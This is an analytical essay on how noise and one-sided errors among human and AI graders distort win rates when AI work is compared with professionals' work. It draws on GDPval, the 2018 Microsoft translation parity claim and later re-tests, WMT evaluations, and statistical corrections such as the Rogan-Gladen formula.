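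Having graders discuss a disagreement is a more direct test of whether one of them made a mistake. Two accountants who disagree about the tax return will probably agree once one of them points to the total, while the marketing directors may still disagree after an hour. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for political texts, disagreement that better task design could reduce from disagreement that follows from who the annotators are. Graders should vote again in private after the discussion, because a junior partner who gives way to a senior one would otherwise appear to have corrected a mistake.

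### Information or noise?

Researchers who label text for AI training have argued for years about whether disagreement between annotators is error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, reports that older methods assume each text has one hidden true label and attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators, while newer methods try to predict how different people or groups will answer. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for disagreement that arises because people genuinely differ or because several answers are plausible.

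One argument for this view is that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work that found this and concluded that noise alone couldn't explain it. Persistence by itself is weak evidence, because if every rater had a 40% chance of giving the wrong answer, the split would also stay near 60–40 however many people voted. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) adds that trained coders, online workers and AI models tend to disagree about the same texts, and attributes this to ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules. That counts against blaming a few bad annotators, but everyone also makes more random errors on close calls, so the pattern is consistent with either ambiguity or random error.

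Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe another source of apparent disagreement. A grader may think "AI wins" and "tie" are both reasonable verdicts but have to choose one, so two graders with identical opinions can give different answers. The researchers suggest letting graders mark every answer they consider reasonable. In a test of five AI models as judges of toxic comments, the usual method, which reduces human ratings to a single correct label, selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by their method.

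The best recent evidence against attributing expert disagreement mainly to legitimate differences of opinion comes from medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. At least one physician dissented in 22.5 percent of cases. For some of the questions, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether information was missing or the wording unclear, and whether the medicine was unsettled. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases with missing information or unclear wording, 13.4 percent where the only problem was unsettled medicine, and 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. If legitimate differences of medical opinion were the main cause, disagreement should be more common where medicine has no settled answer.

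This is a good reason not to assume that experts who disagree have deep professional differences. It doesn't show that they were careless, though, because two careful physicians can fill a gap in a question with different assumptions. The categories also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so the researchers couldn't separate passing lapses from steady opinions about particular cases. They call both noise, following Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, but others would call the steady opinions information.

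The statistical model in *NUTMEG* (2025) gives less weight to incompetent annotators and spammers, but infers separate answers for groups that consistently differ. A test of legal memos could similarly report separate results for litigators and in-house lawyers.

### Which number to use

To predict whether a client will like an AI system's marketing plan, a firm should use the preference share, assuming that clients have roughly the same tastes as the graders. It should correct for careless grading only if the client will read more carefully than the graders did. If the client will skim the plan, the uncorrected win rate may be the better forecast.

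The consensus share suits decisions that a group makes by majority, such as a partnership choosing which style of memo to adopt for each kind of case. Neither the consensus share nor the preference share reliably measures correctness. If seven in ten accountants overlook a wrong total in the AI system's tax return and prefer that return, the system's preference share on the task is 70 percent and the consensus favours it, but the return is still wrong. To measure correctness, the reference verdict has to come from someone who checks the sums.

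Claude Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rate of 47.6 percent is a share of individual verdicts, though Patwardhan and colleagues summarize it as a share of tasks. If the verdicts had split in the same proportions on each of the 220 tasks, most graders would have preferred the human's work every time.

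## Errors that favour one side, and past claims of human parity

The formula for balanced noise uses a single flip rate, so it assumes that graders are as likely to overlook a win the AI system deserves as one the professional deserves. That assumption will often be wrong. Suppose a lawyer's memo is dull but sound, while the AI system's memo is clear and well laid out but relies on a case that a higher court has since overturned. A grader can see the clarity in the first paragraph but has to look up the case to find the problem.

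### Two error rates

Let q1 be the probability that a grader gives the AI system a win when it deserves one, and q0 the probability that a grader gives it a loss when it deserves one. The more general formula from Gao and colleagues uses these two probabilities. The AI system keeps a share q1 of the wins it deserves and also picks up a share 1 − q0 of the professional's. If its true win rate is p, its observed win rate is

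w = q1·p + (1 − q0)(1 − p)

The errors cancel out when the AI system gains as many wins by mistake as it loses:

(1 − q0)(1 − p) = (1 − q1)p

Solving for p gives the value toward which errors pull the win rate, v:

v = (1 − q0) / ((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

The formula for w then becomes

w = v + (q1 + q0 − 1)(p − v)

Grader errors multiply the distance between the true win rate and the pull value, v, by q1 + q0 − 1. The pull value is 50 percent only if the two error rates, 1 − q0 and 1 − q1, are equal.

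For the memos, suppose q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.6, because the AI system's strengths are easy to see and its mistakes are hard to spot. The pull value is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent. If the AI system deserves to win 40 of 100 comparisons, graders give it 36 of those and 24 of the 60 it deserves to lose. It finishes with 60 wins instead of 40, which reverses the result.

The graders in this example got 28 verdicts wrong. With the same number of mistakes but a balanced flip rate of 0.28, the AI system would have scored about 46 percent. Unlike balanced noise, lopsided errors can therefore lift a weaker AI system above 50 percent, however many tasks the testers add.

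The graders in each column below are right 75 percent of the time on average across the two kinds of comparison:

| True win rate | Observed, balanced errors (q1 = q0 = 0.75) | Observed, errors favour the AI system (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.6) | Observed, errors favour the professional (q1 = 0.6, q0 = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| 20% | 35% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 35% |
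| 60% | 55% | 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 65% | 80% | 50% |

Errors that favour one side also change when AI appears to reach parity. In the earlier example, AI's true win rate rose steadily from 10 percent and reached parity after two years. AI would appear to reach parity after six months if errors favoured it as in the table, and after three and a half years if they favoured the professional.

The error rates may also change as AI systems write better, because the systems' remaining mistakes may become harder to find. If the true win rate stays at 40 percent and q1 at 0.9, but q0 falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the observed win rate rises from 48 to 60 percent, even though the AI system's work has not improved relative to the professional's.

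### Could this happen on GDPval?

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored about 60 percent against professionals, with ties counted as half a win. Graders with a q1 of 0.95 and a q0 of 0.68 would give about the same score to a system that deserved to win only 45 percent of the time. Two such graders, erring independently, would agree on about 72 percent of comparisons, close to the 71 percent that Patwardhan and colleagues found for earlier models. So neither the score nor the agreement rate rules out that GPT-5.2 Thinking deserved to win only 45 percent of the time.

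That isn't evidence that it happened. The graders were professionals and the blinding was imperfect, so they could just as well have been biased the other way. Larger leads are also harder to explain this way. Even if graders recognised every win that an evenly matched AI system deserved, they would have to mark 20 percent of its deserved losses as wins for it to score 60 percent, and 70 percent of those losses for it to score 85 percent.

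Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) discuss the same difficulty with AI graders in *Skewed Score*, noting that the usual agreement measures cannot separate random disagreement from systematic bias. They cite studies that found AI graders preferring longer answers, answers from their own model, and machine-written text over human writing. They propose a regression that predicts each verdict from facts about the grader and the answer, such as whether the grader is a person, which AI system wrote the answer and how long it is. A strong effect of length could indicate bias, though longer answers are sometimes better. They demonstrate the method on simulated data. The regression would not expose a mistake that every grader makes, such as missing the overturned case.

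### Microsoft's parity claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. It defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the system's scores and the translators'. Noisy scores make this definition easier to meet, because noise can hide a real difference.

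Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time. They rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 and a human translation that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings each.

The study was careful by the standards of the time. The workers were not rating at random, since they gave Google Translate's output from the previous October an average of 54.1. The researchers inserted deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers, repeated the test on different sets of sentences, and said that their result might not extend to other kinds of text or other languages.

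### Professional translators look again

Two teams re-tested the claim later that year, using Microsoft's published translations. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the human and machine versions. Some saw the Chinese and chose the version that better conveyed its meaning, while others saw only the English and chose the version that read better. Both groups judged single sentences and whole news articles.

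| What the translators judged | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Machine's score, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | 54.1% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | 42.5% |
| English style, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | 40.4% |
| English style, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | 36.3% |

The machine was slightly ahead on meaning when translators judged single sentences, by a margin that could easily be chance, and significantly behind when they judged whole articles. The translators agreed with each other 50 percent of the time on sentences and 49 percent on articles. They would have agreed less on sentences if they had been guessing more there, so the 12-point difference looks more like bias than noise.

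A likely cause is that single sentences hid a kind of mistake that only the machine made. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately. In one article about an app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A translator who sees only one of those sentences can't notice the inconsistency. In the two-rate model, removing the rest of the article lowered q0 and probably had little effect on q1.

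The evidence for this is thin. The sentence figures for meaning come from only two translators. Both favoured the machine less on whole articles, where one translator's score for it fell from 58 to 52 percent and the other's from 50 to 35. Läubli and colleagues excluded the sentence verdicts of two more translators, who had also judged articles containing some of the same sentences. Those two put the machine behind even on sentences, at 48 and 42 percent. They may have already noticed the machine's mistakes in the articles, or they may just have liked its work less.

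The results on English style are more consistent with noise. The machine was behind in both formats. When translators saw whole articles, its score fell further below 50 percent and agreement rose from 45 to 55 percent, as would happen if there were less random error.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) compared the judgments of two professional translators with those of three bilingual researchers who worked on language technology. All five read the sentences of each article in order and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations. Toral's team converted the rankings into scores on a single scale, much like Elo ratings. On articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's, while the bilingual researchers put it only 0.38 points ahead.

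Some of that difference was noise. The non-professionals agreed with one another less than the professionals did, with a kappa of 0.13 against 0.25 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But extra noise should shrink every gap by about the same factor. The non-professionals' gaps between Google and the other two translations were about two-thirds as large as the professionals', while their gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was little more than a third as large. This suggests some leniency toward Microsoft's system as well, though with only five evaluators the evidence is weak. The non-professionals could also be lenient toward human translations. In two examples of faulty human translations, both professionals preferred Microsoft's version, while at least one non-professional rated the two as equal.

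Part of the parity result came from the test material rather than the graders. About half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On these sentences, Toral and colleagues found Microsoft's system slightly ahead of the human translation, though not significantly. When they re-analysed the crowd workers' original ratings for the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly ahead. The crowd workers may have judged the easier sentences correctly. Including those sentences raised the machine's true standing on the test, but made the test a worse measure of how the machine would handle real Chinese news.

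Members of both groups then combined their results in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They attributed the finding of parity to weaknesses in the evaluation's design, and found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine's.

### Crowd workers against professionals

The largest comparison of the two kinds of grader came a few years later. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same translations on the same scale, from 0 to 6, with the rest of the document visible. These are some of the average ratings for translations from English into German:

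| Translation | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Heavily paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-rated machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-rated machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals saw a gap of 1.21 points between the best human translation and the best machine system, and the crowd workers saw a gap of 0.20. Random error that raises some ratings and lowers others would average out and leave the gaps unchanged. But the gaps shrink if raters give similar scores to everything or rate some sentences without reading them properly, much as guessing moves a win rate towards 50%.

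Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, though. The crowd workers' gap between the best and worst machine systems was about 40 percent as large as the professionals', but their gap between the best human translation and the best machine was only about 17 percent as large. The paraphrased translation, which linguists had produced by rewording existing human translations as much as possible, fared worst. The professionals ranked it above every machine system, but the crowd workers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues attributed this to a bias toward literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. The crowd workers' margins were only 0.07 points or less, but balanced noise should have left the paraphrase with part of its 0.37-point lead over the best machine.

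The results for Chinese into English look more like plain noise. The professionals rated both human translations at least 0.26 points above the best machine translation. The crowd workers' average scores for all ten translations fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and the two human translations ranked second and seventh.

A separate group of crowd workers had rated many of the same translations for WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. They saw a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original, and ranked the other human translation last of nine. That ranking is not strong evidence against the crowd's judgement, because if noise had made all nine translations seem alike, the human one would still have come last one time in nine.

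### Untrained readers and GPT-3

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked untrained online workers whether short stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. The study tested whether readers could identify the source, not whose work was better. Half of the texts were by people. Readers were right 57.9 percent of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 49.9 percent of the time when they came from its successor, GPT-3. With GPT-3, readers' agreement with each other was also close to chance.

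These readers were biased as well as noisy. They answered "human" about 65 percent of the time, almost as often for GPT-3's texts as for people's. In the two-rate model, q1 and q0 then add up to about 1, so the factor q1 + q0 − 1 is close to zero and the observed rate stays near the pull value, 65 percent, whatever share of the texts people wrote. Had every text come from GPT-3, about 65 percent of the verdicts would still have been "human". Showing readers one text of each kind and asking which was human would have removed this bias, but the readers would still have been guessing.

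The readers' explanations suggest why their errors favoured one side. Many underestimated what a machine could write. One decided that a person must have written a GPT-3 story because a machine wouldn't understand a pirate wanting to be home with his wife and son. Comments about spelling, style and other aspects of form were nearly twice as common as comments about content.

Clark and colleagues then gave other readers three practice texts with the answers explained. Comments about content became more common than comments about form, but accuracy rose only to 55 percent. Readers who mostly judge form are likely to miss a wrong figure in a well-written report. That is a reason to distrust quick quality ratings by untrained people, but it is much weaker evidence about professionals grading work in their own field.

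### Translation in 2024 and after

Later WMT evaluations removed several of the weaknesses that critics had found in 2018, and machines did better. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed the WMT evaluations in which annotators mark and classify each error in a translation. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference translation came first in five of the six language pairs they could check. In 2024, no human reference came first in any of the three pairs. The Japanese-to-Chinese reference finished second, the English-to-Spanish reference eighth, and the two English-to-German references sixth and ninth.

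*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with professional annotators and whole documents. The organisers used only texts first written in the source language and picked harder ones where they had enough material. Human translations were in the top group, whose members the test could not tell apart, in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system in 14 pairs.

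Missing context and translated source texts can't explain those results, so the machines' lead is much more credible than Microsoft's tie was in 2018. Automatic graders still made errors that favoured one side. They ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but the human annotators placed it well below the best systems. Kim and colleagues found that automatic metrics also perform poorly when someone swaps the names in a reference translation, for example replacing a little-known painter with Pablo Picasso. People who saw the original text beside a clean translation and a deliberately corrupted one preferred the clean version 99.8 percent of the time. But the planted error was the only difference between the two versions, which makes it far easier to notice than a mistake in one of two independently written memos.

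The WMT comparisons are still hard on the human side, because a single human translation competes with many machine systems and the top system's score will partly reflect luck. The human translations also vary greatly in quality. In 2023, the human reference translation from Chinese into English ranked 12th of 16, with at least one error in 87 percent of its segments, while the one from English into German ranked first of 13. A machine that beats one commissioned translation may therefore lose to a better translator. The same caution applies to GDPval, which has only one human deliverable per task.

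## Measuring how often graders err

Testers usually have no reference verdict to check their graders against, so they can't count mistakes directly. But they often have two or more grades on the same pair of deliverables. If the graders make mistakes independently, the rate at which they disagree shows how often they are wrong.

### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose two graders judge the same pair and have the same flip rate, e. They agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². The agreement rate, a, is therefore

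a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Doubling a and subtracting 1 gives 1 − 4e + 4e², which is the square of 1 − 2e:

(1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1

Since 1 − 2e is the attenuation factor, testers can get it by taking the square root of 2a − 1.

GDPval's human graders agreed 70.8 percent of the time. Doubling 0.708 and subtracting 1 gives 0.416, and the square root of that is about 0.65. The flip rate is then about 0.18, and random errors would remove roughly a third of the distance between the true win rate and 50 percent. (A flip rate of 0.82 would produce the same agreement, but experienced professionals are presumably right more often than they are wrong.)

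| Agreement rate | Flip rate | Attenuation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 70.8% (GDPval) | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.89 |

If the two graders have different flip rates, 2a − 1 equals the product of their attenuation factors. We can use this to estimate the error rate of GDPval's automated grader, an AI system that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 65.7 percent of the time, only about 5 points less than they agreed with each other. Dividing 2 × 0.657 − 1 = 0.314 by the experts' attenuation factor of 0.645 gives about 0.49 for the automated grader. It would therefore get about 26 percent of verdicts wrong, against 18 percent for an expert. Some of those errors may be bias, since the grader is based on GPT-5 and Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed less with the experts on the work of capable OpenAI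 models.

Many researchers report kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, instead of the raw agreement rate. Walter and Irwig (1988) warn in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that kappa falls when one outcome is much more common than the other, even if the graders are just as accurate. In the flip model, graders with a flip rate of 0.18 would have a kappa of about 0.42 if the two sides were evenly matched, but only about 0.20 if the AI system deserved to win 10 percent of the time, although their raw agreement rate would be 70.8 percent in both cases.

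### Half credit for ties

The flip model has no ties, so applying it to GDPval is an approximation. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. If one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, their agreement is 0.5.

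The effect of this rule is easy to work out if every pair has a deserving winner and each grader calls a share T of pairs ties, whichever side deserves to win. The formula becomes

2a − 1 = k² + T²

where k is the attenuation factor when ties count as half a win. With GPT-5's tie share of 3.3 percent, k is still about 0.64. With the 21 percent tie share of GPT-5.2 Thinking, the same agreement rate would give about 0.61. Ties are therefore a fairly minor problem for the conversion.

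### A check against GPT-5's losses

The GDPval paper contains another measure of disagreement. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's and asked other experts in the same occupation how serious each failure was. The experts could call the model's work catastrophic, bad, or acceptable but subpar, or they could disagree with the original grader and say it was better than the human's. They chose this last option in 23 percent of ratings.

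In the flip model, a reversal of this kind requires one grader to be right and the other wrong. The chance that the first prefers the human's work and the second prefers the model's is e(1 − e), whoever deserved to win. The experts re-rated only losses, so this has to be divided by the share of comparisons that the model lost, 1 − w:

share reversed = e(1 − e) / (1 − w)

GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent, so e(1 − e) is 0.23 × 0.61, or about 0.14. This gives a flip rate e of about 0.17, close to the 0.18 estimated from the agreement rate.

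The match is less impressive than it looks, because the agreement rate also depends only on e(1 − e). The re-rating confirms how often experts disagree about GPT-5's work, but not that random errors cause the disagreement. The experts could also tell from the wording of the options which side had won the first time, and three of the four options were consistent with that verdict, which may have discouraged some reversals. The most common answer was "acceptable but subpar", so many of GPT-5's losses were probably not very lopsided.

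### What agreement can hide

GDPval's graders agreed most on the weakest models, probably because they made fewer mistakes grading those models' work. If so, the average flip rate of 0.18 is too high for GPT-4o and too low for the strongest models in the paper, and applying it to GPT-5.2 or later models is guesswork.

Difficulty also varies from pair to pair for a single model. Each of these patterns would produce an agreement rate of 70.8 percent when the two sides are near parity:

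| Pattern of errors | Verdicts that are wrong | Attenuation factor near parity |
|---|---|---|
| Same flip rate on every pair | 18% | 0.65 |
| Every grader is right on the same 42% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest | 29% | 0.42 |
| Quality-gap model, with errors mostly on close pairs | 22% | 0.78 |

The coin-toss row assumes that the AI system deserves to win the hard pairs as often as the easy ones. The quality-gap row has more mistakes but less attenuation because mistakes on close pairs mostly cancel out. An attenuation factor of 0.65 is a reasonable middle value for GDPval, but the agreement rate alone doesn't rule out the other values.

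All three rows assume that graders make mistakes independently. If every accountant overlooks the same wrong total in a tax return, they will all agree and all be wrong. Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy, so the conversion overestimates how accurate graders are.

Translation research suggests that hurried graders can miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares groups of annotators marking errors in translations. The annotators at WMT spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked an average of 0.65 errors. Better-qualified annotators who followed the same procedure spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Those using the paper's own method spent more than six minutes and marked 4.66. Some of the extra marks may be fussy, but two people who each spend 34 seconds could easily agree that a translation is fine because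 neither has found the mistakes.

Agreement can't reveal bias either. The lopsided graders in the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking example would agree about as often as GDPval's did.

When one outcome is much more common than the other, a high agreement rate can overstate how consistent graders are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers, about a tenth of all submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee accepted a quarter of its papers, the two would have agreed on about 75 percent of them. Committees that accepted a quarter at random would have agreed on 62.5 percent.

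### What a third grader adds

Latent-class methods can sometimes separate noise from bias. They treat the reference verdict on each pair as hidden ("latent") and estimate the error rates that best explain the graders' votes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed such a method for patient records where the true answer is unknown. They applied it to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

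The method starts with a guess at each true answer, such as the majority vote, and uses those guesses to estimate each rater's error rates. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Gupta and Narayanan used the same approach to estimate annotators' flip rates in pairwise comparisons.

Suppose that all graders share the same q1 and q0, their chances of recognising a deserved win and a deserved loss for the AI system. Three graders can then be enough to determine p, q1 and q0. With two graders, the AI system can get zero, one or two votes on each pair. The shares of pairs with each count add up to 100 percent, so only two of the shares are independent, which is too few to determine three unknowns. In the flip model, q1 and q0 are equal, which leaves only two unknowns. With three graders, there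 are four possible counts and therefore three independent shares, one for each unknown.

Walter and Irwig show that three graders is also the minimum if every grader has different error rates. There are then seven unknowns: two error rates for each grader, plus the true rate. Three graders can vote in eight possible patterns, and the shares of those patterns supply seven independent numbers because they sum to one.

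Suppose an AI system wins 60 percent of grades and any two graders agree 64 percent of the time. This could mean that it deserves to win 69 percent of comparisons and graders flip 24 percent of verdicts at random. It could also mean that it deserves to win only 40 percent, with q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.6. Two graders per pair would produce identical results in both cases, but three would not:

| Votes for the AI system, out of three | Balanced errors, true win rate 69% | Errors favour the AI system, true win rate 40% |
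|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 33% |
| 2 | 32% | 27% |
| 1 | 22% | 27% |
| 0 | 15% | 13% |

The AI system wins many more 2–1 votes than it loses if the graders' errors are balanced, but wins and loses them equally often if the errors favour it. The differences are only about five points in each of those rows, so testers would need several hundred pairs to see them clearly. GDPval has three graders for each of a model's 660 attempts, so OpenAI could make this comparison with its own data.

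Walter and Irwig give a medical example in which three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Two of the readers agreed on 96 percent of the X-rays, which the flip formula would convert to an error rate of about 2 percent. But the latent-class estimates show that each of them missed about a quarter of the men who had the condition. Only about 5 percent of the men had it, so those misses hardly affected the agreement rate. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 or 12 percentage points on the share of cases missed.

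The remaining reader appeared less accurate than the other two. But Walter and Irwig point out that the same votes could arise if the other two tended to make the same mistakes. When graders share mistakes, the method underestimates error rates and may attribute errors to the wrong grader. Adding a fourth grader lets testers check whether the votes fit the assumption that graders err independently, though the check can easily miss a violation.

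It is doubtful that graders of professional work err independently, because a close pair is hard for all of them. If they all miss that a legal memo cites an overturned case, and prefer that memo, the method will count their choice as correct.

With only two graders, testers can instead use two groups of tasks. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that giving two diagnostic tests to two populations with different rates of disease yields six independent numbers, enough to estimate the six unknowns. For example, two graders could judge an AI system on short tasks, where it usually wins, and on long ones, where it usually loses. But each grader would have to be equally accurate on both groups, and GDPval's agreement rates suggest that accuracy changes with the work being graded.

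### Pairs with a known answer

Testers can avoid many of these assumptions by mixing control pairs into the ordinary grading. These are pairs for which the testers already know something about the right verdict.

Testers might copy a professional's spreadsheet, plant a wrong total in the copy, and ask graders to compare the two. If graders prefer the damaged version in 8 of 40 pairs, the flip rate for that kind of mistake is about 20 percent. To look for bias, the testers could start with pairs of AI and human deliverables that a careful panel considers about equal. They would then plant a serious error in the AI system's work in half of the pairs and in the professional's work in the other half. Graders who catch the professional's errors more often than the AI system's are biased toward the AI system.

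If graders compare two identical copies of a deliverable, the right verdict is a tie. Graders who must pick a winner should choose each copy about half the time, and a preference for the copy shown first would reveal an order effect. Changing only the fonts and layout of one copy would show how many verdicts depend on appearance.

Having graders compare two human deliverables on the same test provides a human baseline, including how often graders call ties and how often they agree. This comparison is most useful when one deliverable is known to be better. For example, if graders prefer a senior lawyer's memo to a trainee's only 52 percent of the time, an AI system's score of 48 percent against the senior lawyer is weak evidence that its work is as good.

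A senior expert's verdict is less reliable as a known answer because the expert can also be wrong. Walter and Irwig caution that testers who treat a fallible observer as error-free will overestimate everyone else's errors. If their mistakes were independent, a grader who is wrong 18 percent of the time would disagree with a senior expert who is wrong 10 percent of the time on about 24 percent of pairs.

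### Assay sensitivity

Drug researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is no worse than an established one. Two drugs will look alike if they work equally well or if the trial is too poorly run to tell them apart. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. It lists misclassified outcomes among the faults that can hide a real difference.

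It also describes a problem of incentives. A company has a strong reason to run a careful trial when it wants to prove its drug superior, since mistakes would hide the drug's advantage, but less reason when it wants to show the drug is "no worse". It still has some reason, because some kinds of sloppiness widen the margin of error and make it harder to rule out a meaningful difference. But an AI company with a large budget can narrow the margin of error by adding tasks, without making its graders any more accurate.

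One remedy in the guideline is a three-group trial of the new drug, the established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, this shows that the trial can detect a difference, which makes a close result between the two drugs more believable.

GDPval has something similar, because the graders also judged weak models. GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons, which shows that the graders could recognise a large gap, but not that they could recognise a small one. The crowd workers in Microsoft's 2018 study could also tell that Google Translate was much worse, but their ratings didn't reveal the subtler faults in Microsoft's own system. A control should be about as hard to judge as the comparison it is meant to support.

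Several recent AI evaluations include some kind of control:

- Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, present a tool for evaluating translations that supports attention checks and shows testers how often annotators pass them. The organisers of WMT's 2026 evaluation use it. In a trial of the tool, ten bilingual speakers gave three translation models average scores of about 95, 69 and 33 out of 100, so they could plainly tell those models apart.
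- *EduPanel* (2026) tests whether 12 experts on teaching videos notice mistakes in an AI system's scores. The researchers changed 26 of the scores by at least two points each, choosing errors that the experts could verify from the video. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. Another 80 scores were left as correct controls, so an expert who rejected everything would not look perceptive.
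- In the peer-review study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all the quality criteria 60.0 percent of the time, against 48.2 percent for each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

The peer-review study passes one of the FDA's tests because it found a clear difference, which shows that it can detect one. This makes it more informative that the same scientists found no significant difference between the top-rated humans and two other AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. But the clear difference could partly reflect a bias toward how GPT-5.2 presents its criticisms. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated human reviewers would be weaker evidence that the study can detect differences if the same ratings were used to pick those reviewers, since even random ratings would give some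 reviewers higher scores than others.

Controls also need to get harder as AI improves. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) warns that the differences between translation systems may become smaller than the noise in human evaluation. An attention check with a garbled sentence will still catch someone who isn't reading, but passing it is weak evidence that a careful reader can choose between two good translations.

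Patwardhan and colleagues describe training their experts, monitoring how long they took and flagging low-effort work, but don't mention any control pairs. At their average cost of $86 per grade, 200 control grades would add about $17,000 to the roughly $170,000 cost of grading one model. Paying a second professional to do all 220 public tasks would cost about $79,000 at median wages, and testers could reuse that work for every model.

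## Correcting a win rate for grader noise

Once testers have estimated the flip rate, from repeat grades or control pairs, they can run the noise formula backwards. Graders multiply the distance between the true win rate and 50 percent by 1 − 2e, so dividing the observed distance by the same factor restores it:

p = 1/2 + (w − 1/2)/(1 − 2e)

An observed win rate of 38 percent is 12 points below parity. If the flip rate is 0.2, the true gap is 12 divided by 0.6 (1 − 2 × 0.2), or 20 points, so the true win rate is 30 percent. The correction moves every score further from 50 percent, except a score of exactly 50, which it leaves unchanged.

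### When the two error rates differ

If graders make one kind of mistake more often than the other, testers need q1 and q0, the chances that a grader recognises a deserved win and a deserved loss for the AI system. Solving the two-rate formula for p gives

p = (w + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the legal memo example, q1 was 0.9, q0 was 0.6 and the AI system won 60 percent of verdicts. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent, which is the true win rate. If q1 and q0 both equal 1 − e, the Rogan-Gladen formula reduces to the simple one.

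The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is known in medical statistics as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who guesses. When it is small, the correction becomes unstable, because it magnifies every error in w, q0 and q1. Suppose q0 and q1 are both 0.55, so that J is 0.1. An observed win rate of 52 percent then becomes 70 percent, 53 percent becomes 80, and 56 percent becomes an impossible 110. A few lucky verdicts could account for the whole difference between those results. (The division widens the margin of error in the same proportion.)

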